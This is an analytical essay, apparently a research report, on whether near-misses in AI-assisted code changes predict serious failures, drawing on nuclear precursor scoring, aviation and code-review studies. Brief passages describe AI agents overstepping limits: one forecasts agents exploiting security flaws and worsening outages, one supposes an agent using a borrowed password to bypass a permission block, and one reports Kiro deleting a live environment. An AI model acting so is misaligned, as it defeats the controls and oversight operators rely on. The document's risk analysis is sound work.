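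Suppose one change in 400 is dangerous on average. If dangerous changes occur independently, a run of 400 will contain no dangerous changes 37% of the time. Now suppose changes come in groups of 20 that all use the same technique, and a mistaken technique makes the whole group dangerous. At the same average rate, a run of 400 will be clean 95% of the time. The team has effectively run only 20 trials, which rule out only rates above about 14%.

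Different checks can also miss the same dangerous changes. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous changes will together miss 1%. But if the same model does both checks and misses the same changes both times, the two checks together will still miss 10%.

People also repeat mistakes, especially when they copy a colleague's code, so the difference is one of scale. Because mistakes repeat, a single near-miss can reveal a pattern to search for. CrowdStrike did this after its outage and confirmed that no other type of rule supplied the wrong number of values. A team whose AI tool nearly deletes a table should likewise look for the same mistake in changes it has already counted as clean.

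### An old record for a new model

A supplier may replace the model behind a coding tool, or a developer may rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the tool receives with each task. The next change then comes from a different process, even though the product has the same name. If the supplier had replaced the model after change 350, the new version would have had only 50 clean changes before the near-miss, enough to rule out rates above about 6%. How many of the earlier 350 changes should also count depends on how sure the team is that the new version is no worse, as with the updated self-driving cars.

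The new version could make fewer mistakes overall but still make some that the old one never did. The team developed its tests and review habits around the old version's mistakes, so these may be less likely to catch the new ones. This is also an inference, not a measured effect, but Microsoft's load tests had a comparable weakness, since good results on one type of machine did not carry over to another. A prompt update is probably the easier of the two to overlook, because it can be one line in a settings file.

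### More permission after a clean record

A team that trusts its agent because of a clean record may let it do more, even though that record also depended on the barriers around the agent. The agent's later changes are then riskier than the ones that earned the trust, because it can damage more of the system and often faces fewer barriers.

In the earlier case, reviewers miss 10% of dangerous changes, and there is one serious failure every 20 weeks on average. The team has a 61% chance of getting through any ten weeks without a failure. If it drops the review after ten good weeks, it can expect a serious failure every two weeks, although the agent is no worse than before. During those ten weeks, the reviewers would have caught four or five dangerous changes. If the team logs these as near-misses, it can see why it still needs the review even though it has had no failures.

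This argument is also hypothetical, and it isn't evidence of how often teams reason this way. Permissions can also widen just for convenience, as in the case of the two deleted scratch tables.

### Errors of an unfamiliar kind

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who blogs about software failures, replies to Boris Tane, whose company is built on the idea that AI agents should respond first when a live system breaks and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects some teams to try this, giving agents the permission they need to act without a person, and he expects the agents to fix many problems. He predicts that a complicated failure will then come along that the agents can't handle, and that they will make it worse instead of calling for help. The people who arrive late will have to understand both the original fault and whatever the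 agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

Hochstein argues that automation that has to cope with many situations must itself be complex, which makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. His main evidence about agents is an OpenAI talk on security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He likens the agents to a colleague who exploits unknown security flaws to get past the company's own protections and finish a job. He thinks more advanced models will be harder to reason about, because greater ability need not make them more like people.

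The post is a forecast and has no figures on how often agents err in strange ways. The catalogue of 199 agent events gives some reason to doubt it, since most of the hazards in it were mundane. A strange error might also be easier to catch because it looks odd. But reviewers tend to look for mistakes they might make themselves, and developers write tests for failures they can imagine. If Hochstein is right, agents will more often make mistakes that reviewers don't look for and tests don't cover.

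Suppose an agent lacks permission to alter a table, so it tries using another service's password that it found in a log file. The command fails only because the password has expired. If the team had never checked for borrowed passwords, it should search its old logs before treating earlier successful changes as evidence that its agents don't use them.

One such event can't show that the agent's errors are unusual in general. A team can roughly estimate the chance that its next near-miss will be of a new kind with the Good–Turing formula, which biologists use for the similar problem of estimating how many species a survey has missed. The chance is about equal to the share of near-misses so far that were the only one of their kind. If 10 of 20 near-misses were one-offs, the chance is about 50%, and if only two were, it is about 10%. With a single near-miss the formula gives 100%, which is useless,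 and the estimate always depends on how finely the team sorts its events.

The more often new kinds of mistake appear, the less a team gains from writing a test for the last one. A limit on what the agent can reach works even against mistakes nobody predicted, provided the agent can't get around it. In the password example, the agent did get around such a limit, so the team can no longer rely on it, however many changes succeeded before.

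## Do near-misses predict serious accidents in other industries?

Factories, nuclear plants and airports have recorded near-misses for decades, so they offer a better test than software does. Their experience gives little evidence that the total number of near-misses predicts disaster. A single near-miss can still be a strong warning if that kind of event is known to lead to severe harm and few safeguards were left to prevent it.

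### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor events predict major ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich concluded that a company could prevent major accidents by reducing minor ones, and safety programmes relied on the triangle for the next 80 years.

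In 1966 Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found a different triangle, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage and 600 near-misses for each serious injury.

Neither set of numbers is reliable. Heinrich's files have disappeared, so nobody can check the 1931 ratio. Workers also leave many near-misses unreported, so the size of the triangle's bottom layer depends partly on how willing they are to report. If staff at a site start reporting twice as often, that layer gets wider even if the site's risk hasn't changed.

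The ratio also varies with the hazard. British data from the mid-1990s show 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death. In confined spaces such as tanks, figures from 1991 show only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, perhaps because a lack of oxygen rarely causes only a minor injury.

Suppose slips in a factory cause 1,000 minor injuries and one serious one, while work inside tanks causes 12 minor injuries and ten serious ones. Overall, there are 92 minor injuries for each serious one. Halving the number of slips would cut minor injuries by 49% but serious injuries by less than 5%, because the tanks would be as dangerous as before. The record of 401 software changes has the same weakness as the factory's count of minor injuries, because most of the changes were routine.

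### Do minor and major events have the same causes?

Heinrich's conclusion depends on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that near-misses and serious accidents have the same causes in roughly the same proportions. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested this hypothesis on British railway events in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004). They compared 21 types of cause across near-misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. Only three differed significantly, which they considered qualified support for the hypothesis.

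That is weaker support for Heinrich's advice, because two events with the same type of cause can happen in different ways. Inattention might cause both a bruised hand and a derailment, but gloves would prevent only the bruise.

Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl came closer to testing the advice in *The Heinrich Accident Triangle*, a 2010 paper on the oil and gas industry. Minor accidents in the industry had fallen considerably, but deaths had stopped falling five to eight years earlier. Heinrich's original ratio held only in large datasets that combined many kinds of work. Anderson and Denkl argue that supervisors focused too much on common, minor hazards and neglected rare, severe ones. The trend contradicts the prediction that deaths fall along with minor accidents, though it can't prove their explanation.

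One alternative is to select events by how bad they could have been. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the association of oil and gas producers, includes a separate volume of company accounts of "high potential" events. A heavy tool that falls from a platform and lands beside a worker might qualify, but a hundred sprained ankles would not. This method still relies on judgement, and two people may disagree about what could have happened. The US nuclear regulator has replaced part of that judgement with a calculation.

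### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

In 1975, US researchers completed the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. It identified which combinations of failures could cause an accident and calculated how likely each one was. Three years later, a review committee recommended applying the same analysis to real events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

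The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), measures how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. It starts with the reports that plants must file by law when a safety function fails or the plant departs from its licensed design (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). Sattison calls compliance with the reporting rules "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties are severe.

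Staff at Idaho National Laboratory first compare the reports with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, the failure of a safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. They can also keep any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. This step eliminates about 85% of reports. An analyst then looks for a quick reason to dismiss each remaining event, for example that the equipment was degraded but could still do its job, or that the risk was tiny even in a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions.

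For each event that is left, the analyst takes a computer model of the plant, marks which equipment failed, and calculates the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. The model contains event trees, each of which starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at every barrier according to whether it works. The analyst multiplies the chances along each path to get the chance of that sequence, then adds up the chances of the sequences that end in core damage. The calculation includes the chance that operators fix the problem in time.

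Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators that each fail to start one time in 50. If neither starts, the operators restore power too late one time in 20. When the plant loses outside power with both generators in order, the chance of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000

If one generator is already broken, the chance is

1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000

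The NRC's conditional core damage probability is the chance of core damage given what actually went wrong. Calculating it by multiplying the generators' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, which would not be true if, for example, contaminated fuel affected more than one of them.

A broken generator also adds risk when the outside power stays on, because the power might have failed. In such cases the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If this plant loses outside power once every 40 years on average, a generator broken for 90 days raises that chance by about six in a million.

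An event or condition counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The threshold is often higher for disturbances such as emergency shutdowns, which must score above the same plant's risk from permanently losing the systems that normally carry heat away from the reactor.

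### What the scores reveal

The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024 and screened out 141 of them, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts examined the other 24 events further and found that nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection and had no event report.

An event's score may not match how serious it first appears. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically, part of the plant's safety equipment lost outside power, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. The calculated chance of core damage was six in a million, below Waterford's benchmark of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. At Watts Bar in May, an operator closed the wrong valve while the duplicate cooling system was out for maintenance, which disabled both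 systems. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and this event also scored too low to count. A failed gasket on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant was less dramatic, but it counted as a precursor because the generator was exposed to the fault for 195 days.

Precursors also differ in how much risk they carry, but a simple count would give them all the same weight. Hunter lists 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, which both began with a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

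Changes in counts this small also take a long time to detect. Sixteen precursors in the last three years involved emergency generators, which equals the highest three-year total in the programme's history, yet the ten-year trend was not statistically significant. Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That may be true, but with about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise could easily go undetected.

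The scores are hard to check because core damage almost never happens. From the precursors of 1969 to 1979, the programme estimated that core damage would occur once in about 435 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). For 1980 and 1981, after Three Mile Island had led to changes at many plants, the estimate was once in 6,250. The United States has since run roughly 100 reactors for 45 years without core damage. The 1970s rate implies about ten accidents over that period, and the later rate implies 0.7. The record therefore rules out the 1970s rate for modern plants but can't show whether the later rate is right or ten times too high. Large precursors have become rare. According to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for the annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences.

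In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors, but it set aside another 53 potentially significant events because analysts lacked information or found them impractical to model. The NRC has also changed its criteria and models so often that Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the reports.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet, while the jet was descending towards runway 33. They collided at about 278 feet. Homendy, the head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explained in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*,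 that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives an unusually complete set of figures for what came before. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. Radar recorded these encounters between commercial airplanes and helicopters, with the closer ones also included in the first row:

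| Sideways distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,100 |

Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near-misses. The airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from airplanes they could see, and radar data don't show when they were doing so. None of the encounters ended in a collision, but the crash came four weeks after the period ended. The earlier lack of collisions was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 944,179 operations without a collision rule out only rates above 3.2 per million. The airport handled about 290,000 operations a year, so the record was consistent with almost one collision a year.

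One widely used indicator made the airport look safer than average, but it had no data from the place where the aircraft were closest together. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Between 2020 and 2025, flights near the airport received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The system does not issue them below 900 feet, to avoid disrupting landings and take-offs, and the helicopter route was far below that.

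Better evidence existed, but the people who could have acted on it either didn't have it or didn't use it that way. Homendy describes several examples:

- Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. Some of the reports in the various systems described problems that the investigation later found, including helicopters above their permitted altitude and one controller handling both airplanes and helicopters.
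- An automated system at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near-collisions, and they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.
- PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the FAA's radar-based data on distances between aircraft. The Army didn't take part in the national data-sharing programme, and its own system contained no near-miss reports from the area.
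- Helicopter crews often didn't know that they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

The NTSB reports that after the accident, the FAA analysed 523 helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 and found that 49% had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA already had the radar data but had not used it to track how often helicopters exceeded the limit.

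The clearest warning came in 2013, when a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and made similar proposals in later years, but the FAA didn't adopt them. It also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. The probable cause given in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the position of the route, the FAA's failure to review its data or act on recommendations, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the workload in the control tower.

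Investigators knew in hindsight which runway and route to examine. A fair test of whether encounter counts predict collisions would include airports with similar counts and no collision. That comparison is difficult because there is no standard definition of a close encounter (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The NTSB has asked the FAA to create a definition and to publish a database of encounters.

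More alerts alone would not have solved the problem. In the half hour before the crash, the tower's conflict alarm was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions, and Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of such alarms are nuisance alarms. The 2013 near-miss was more useful than thousands of ordinary encounters because it showed a specific path to a collision. Anyone who then compared the helicopter chart with the approach to runway 33 could have seen that the gap between the two routes was at most 75 feet, and that avoiding a collision depended largely on pilots spotting other aircraft, sometimes in the dark.

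### Scoring a software near-miss

A software team can rank its near-misses using the nuclear regulator's measure, the probability that the remaining barriers would fail given what had already failed. For change 401, the only barrier left was that the reviewer might happen to look at the file. If reviewers look half the time, the chance of losing the table was 50%. Now suppose a compulsory test had stopped the same change before it reached the reviewer. If the test misses 1% of such deletions, the chance of loss would have been 1% of 50%, or 0.5%. The real change 401 was therefore 100 times as likely to lose the table.

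The method also works for dangerous conditions before anything has gone wrong, such as the production access of the coding agents that deleted two scratch tables. Suppose an agent with that access runs 20 database commands a day for 90 days, and one command in 10,000 would delete the wrong table. The chance of at least one wrong deletion is about 16%. If the agent had to ask for confirmation and people caught 90% of the mistakes, the chance would be under 2%. Switching off confirmation therefore adds more than 14 percentage points of risk, even if all 1,800 commands are harmless.

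A rough event tree is enough to start with. The NRC's first models covered only four kinds of disturbance, with one set of trees for each of the two US reactor designs. A software team might begin with a deleted table, a leaked password and a faulty settings change, and list what would stop each one.

Software teams would find it much harder to reach the precision of the later nuclear models. They have no agreed set of accident paths, and the outcome is less clear, because a serious failure could mean lost data, a long outage or a leak of private information. Nuclear plants also change slowly enough for analysts to catch up. The NRC took 15 years to move from generic trees to models of individual plants, and it didn't finish analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. A team that ships 200 changes a week could make its tree obsolete within days, for example by giving an agent a new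 permission that creates a path missing from the tree. Trees for backups and production access may last longer, because teams probably change those less often than the code.

The regulator can also estimate how often a generator fails by counting failures in regular tests and real emergencies. The failure probabilities for the software barriers here are invented, so a team that wants a meaningful score has to measure how often its own reviewers and tests miss a dangerous change.

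## How often are faults in AI-assisted changes caught, and how often missed?

A barrier's miss rate is the number of faults that get past it divided by the number that reach it. Researchers can rarely count either for AI-assisted changes, because some faults go unnoticed for months. They count visible events instead, such as failed tests, reviewers' objections and reverts.

Those counts suggest that AI-assisted changes have more problems than human-written ones before release, but it is not clear that developers revert them more often afterwards. The barriers may be catching the extra faults. However, in several of the settings researchers have studied, people now review each change less closely than they did before coding agents became common.

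### Errors fixed before a commit

Most research on AI-written code starts from commits, the changes saved to a project's permanent history, so it leaves out mistakes that the tool made and fixed before committing. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) recovered some of these mistakes from a project in which Anthropic's Claude models wrote all the code and tests. The finished program has about 21,000 lines and works out data formats from compiled Apple software.

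Leith searched the session transcripts for places where a test failed, Claude edited something, and the test then passed. Claude sometimes produced the same pattern by breaking working code on purpose to check that a test would fail, so an AI model read each case to separate deliberate breakages from real errors. A person checked every case the model classified as an error.

Claude generated code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it made a real error that it fixed before committing. Four of these errors were in the program and eight were in newly written tests. In the other three, Claude had changed the program correctly but had not updated the tests to match.

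Four in 105 is 3.8%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 9.4%. This rate also covers only the errors that the tests exposed. No test failed on the other 90 occasions, but Claude had written the tests. Some faults evidently got past them. Between 16 and 21 of the project's 210 commits, depending on which of two AI models classified them, responded to a problem that had already turned up, such as another program rejecting the tool's output.

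It is unclear whether 14.3% is high, because human developers also fix mistakes before they commit, and Leith knows of no measurement of how often they do. Most of these errors are not near-misses, because an error that lasts a few minutes in a working copy is not close to reaching a live service.

### Build failures and reverts

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed code changes from writing to live use. The researchers work at Google and had data on 3.52 million changes that developers at a large technology company submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools recorded which characters came from an AI tool as developers worked, so the researchers didn't have to guess afterwards which code was AI-generated. Over the year, the AI-generated share of code in the main languages rose from 29% to 69%.

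The researchers compared outcomes for C++, a language common in software that must run fast. A build is the automated process that turns code into a working program, and sanitizers are tools that check a running program for errors such as memory misuse. A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the author must resolve before submitting the change.

| Outcome | AI-generated changes relative to human-written ones |
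|---|---|
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times |
| Blocking review threads | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers catch fatal errors before deployment or immediately during it. The figures are equally consistent with these barriers having to stop more faulty changes than before. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 human-written changes are faulty, and that the barriers stop 90 and developers later revert the other ten. If AI-generated changes follow the ratios in the table, 130 of every 1,000 are faulty, and developers revert nine. The barriers then stop 121 faulty changes instead of 90, and their miss rate falls from 10% to 7%. If the miss rate returned to 10%, developers would revert 13 changes instead of nine.

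In this example, the barriers work well, and the service depends on them more than before, so the low revert rate is no reason to cut back on review.

The example treats build failures as a guide to faults of every kind, which gives them too much weight. Code that won't compile can't reach users, and the build will reject it just as reliably however many such changes there are. The near-doubling of blocking threads is more worrying because people have to deal with them, and their time is limited.

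The ratios are also not adjusted for the size of the changes. The typical AI-generated change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for a human-written one, so it had more code that could break a build. Size could account for much of the difference. Because the changes were longer, AI-generated code could also have received fewer comments per line, even though it received more per change.

Reverts also miss gradual increases in resource use, because developers are unlikely to revert a change for that reason. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in functions written largely by AI tools than in mostly human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. Review did not reliably stop inefficient AI-generated code either, since longer reviews and extra rounds had no clear link to whether it got through.

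### More changes for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double developers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before somebody merges it into the main version of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

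The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

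Percentages understate this shift because there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 early ones. On that scale, the number that nobody had reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65.

He and colleagues saw no jump in reverts, but they measured the share of pull requests that are themselves reverts, not the share of AI-authored pull requests that were later reverted. They estimate that the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. A developer who used to open 25 pull requests a month, one of them a revert, would now open 45, with an average of 1.4 reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 4% to 3.1%, but the number, which is what affects users of the service, would rise by 40%.

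Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new AI-written code. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that counting reverts and quick fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. The share of merged pull requests formally reviewed by a second person stayed at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but that gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor.

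The only clear drop in review rates was among 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of pull requests. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but later under 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, the later share was about 40%.

Comments fell much more widely. By mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and 46% on the others. But the median regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, that growth alone would have cut the rate to about 35% of its earlier level, so they may be working as hard as ever.

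Fewer review comments do not necessarily mean more missed faults, because AI tools may now fix trivial problems before a reviewer sees them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The results were mixed. Among those who had used AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought the opposite. But among developers who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. In the same comparison, 40% said they saw subtly wrong code more often and 26% said they saw it less often.

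These are impressions from the 9% of invited developers who responded, so they are weak evidence of how many faults get through. In an example from one interview, an AI tool fixed a local problem in a way that would have broken email viewing for nearly everyone, and the team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code.

Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Of those asked about their use of AI review, 79% relied on it to understand changes, but in Leith's project about one in ten of Claude's explanations of how existing code worked was wrong. A reviewer who accepts a wrong explanation may approve a change for the wrong reason.

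### What happens after merge

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 open-source pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five coding agents opened most of them, and 4,027 opened by people served as a comparison. Kraishan took the most-changed file in each of the 26,283 merged pull requests that could be followed for 90 days and looked for later commits to that file whose messages described a revert.

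| Who opened the pull request | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from the human revert rate by more than chance would easily explain. An average over all the agents hides this because Codex accounts for three-quarters of the sample. The agents' combined revert rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex it is about 13%, slightly above the human rate.

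Developers also choose which agent to use for which task, so Codex may have been given easier tasks. Maintainers, the people who run a project, had also already filtered the pull requests, merging 83% of those from Codex but only 43% of those from Copilot. The rejected ones probably include many faults that maintainers caught, although maintainers also reject pull requests that are duplicates or add features nobody wants.

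Kraishan's way of finding reverts misses faults that somebody fixed without calling the fix a revert. It could also count the revert of an unrelated change to the same file, which would inflate the rate for files that many people edit.

A breaking change alters code that other software relies on, for example by renaming a function, and can stop that software from working. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in pull requests to Python projects. They compared the code before and after each file edit and checked the differences against 17 known patterns. The table gives the share of file edits that contained at least one potential breaking change. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and chores are routine upkeep.

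| Kind of work | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents appear twice as safe as people overall, but they did worse in three of the five kinds of work. A team that uses agents mainly for upkeep can expect them to be less safe than people. The human pull requests were also much larger, with about 36 file edits each compared with five for the agents, so a few very large ones may have strongly influenced the human rate.

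Ferdous and colleagues call these potential breaking changes, because renaming a function does no harm if nothing else uses it. They also don't report limiting the sample to merged pull requests. Their figures therefore cover faults in the changes that agents and people submit, but don't show how many of those faults got past the barriers.

### Why the figures disagree

Each of these studies measures reverts differently. Tran and colleagues compare the revert rates of AI-generated and human-written changes, He and colleagues report what share of all work consists of reverts, and Kraishan searches commit messages for signs of a revert. A team therefore can't directly compare the 0.9, the 3.1% in the worked example and the 6.1%. All three measures also depend on somebody noticing the fault and choosing to undo the change. If AI tools make repairs quicker to write, developers may revert less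 often even though faults are just as common.

The settings also differ. The company in the C++ study has central review, standard builds and monitoring of its live software. Open-source projects range from those run by large foundations to those run by a single volunteer, who may have few tests. A low revert rate is better evidence that changes have few faults when somebody is checking for them.

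Studies also differ in which AI-assisted changes they can find. Kraishan and Ferdous et al. both used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched the histories of more than 180 million code repositories. They found that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects where commits reveal the use of Claude Code, while a count based on commits misses nearly all projects that use Codex.

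The work missing from AIDev may also be riskier. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents working through pull requests show up mostly in feature work, while those that developers run in their own editors show up mostly in maintenance. Ferdous and colleagues found that agents do worse than people at maintenance. Averages from AIDev could therefore make agents look safer than they are in everyday use, though nobody has checked this directly.

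Human comparison groups probably contain some AI-written code. In the study of the output target, 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of AI tools had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored. This mixing makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Finally, the data are old for this field. Kraishan's pull requests end in July 2025, and Tran and colleagues pooled a year of data from different models and could not separate them. All these rates are therefore rough starting points for a team using a late-2026 model.

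### DORA and the vendor surveys

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams about how they work and how well they deliver. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) includes a global survey from June and July 2025. In it, 95% of respondents relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

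Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarizes the 2025 report as finding that AI improves throughput, "often at the cost of stability". Throughput is how much a team releases and how fast. DORA usually judges stability by how often a release needs an urgent repair or causes unplanned work. Harvey told TechTarget that it was unsurprising for throughput to improve before instability falls, because the pressure to move faster comes first. That implies stability will recover later, but a survey from a single summer can't show whether it will.

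DORA's finding and the modest revert rates elsewhere can both be true, because urgent repairs count against stability even when nobody reverts anything. DORA relies on what people report about their teams, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as working under tighter deadlines. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that reverts capture all the instability, but weaker evidence that AI itself causes it.

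Commercial surveys deserve less weight. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes one that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Undo, a company that uses AI to find the causes of software faults. Undo benefits if customers believe such faults are becoming more common, and a sponsor can influence a survey's questions.

Survey questions about outages caused by AI-written code would be hard to answer accurately, even for honest respondents, because they may not know who or what wrote the faulty line and outages often have several causes. A count of "AI-related" outages is also uninformative without a comparison. If AI tools write 70% of a company's code and are exactly as reliable as its developers, about 70% of the outages that start with faulty code will involve AI-written code.

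Records of actual work are better evidence than opinions, even when a vendor collects them. Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites the vendor's own data, not DORA's, on more than 10,000 developers. AI assistants were associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, but measures of delivery across whole organisations stayed flat. These figures don't count outages.

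Researchers at AI companies have commercial interests too. Google sells coding tools, so it benefits from a low revert rate for AI-generated code. But Tran and colleagues explain how they identified AI-generated code and report results unfavourable to it, so readers can judge the evidence for themselves.

### The missing link to serious failures

None of these studies connects near-misses with later serious failures, and most of the events they count aren't near-misses. A misspelt name that breaks a build would not have deleted a database, and a reviewer's comment may only concern style. The studies also don't record whether a reliable barrier or chance stopped a fault. That distinction is what made change 401 in the invented example alarming.

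To test whether dangerous near-misses predict serious failures, researchers would have to rate how dangerous each near-miss was and follow many teams for long enough to see serious failures. Suppose 5% of teams with few dangerous near-misses have a serious failure within a year, compared with 10% of teams with many. Researchers would need to follow about 435 teams of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The teams would also have to be equally willing to report near-misses.

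## Did warnings come before the serious failures involving AI tools?

Without such a study, the best available evidence comes from individual failures. Some kind of warning came before each failure below, although the people in charge had not always seen it. But these cases became public because something went wrong, so it is easy to overestimate how reliable such warnings are.

### Amazon's interruption of December 2025

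In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*) that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that shows customers their AWS spending.

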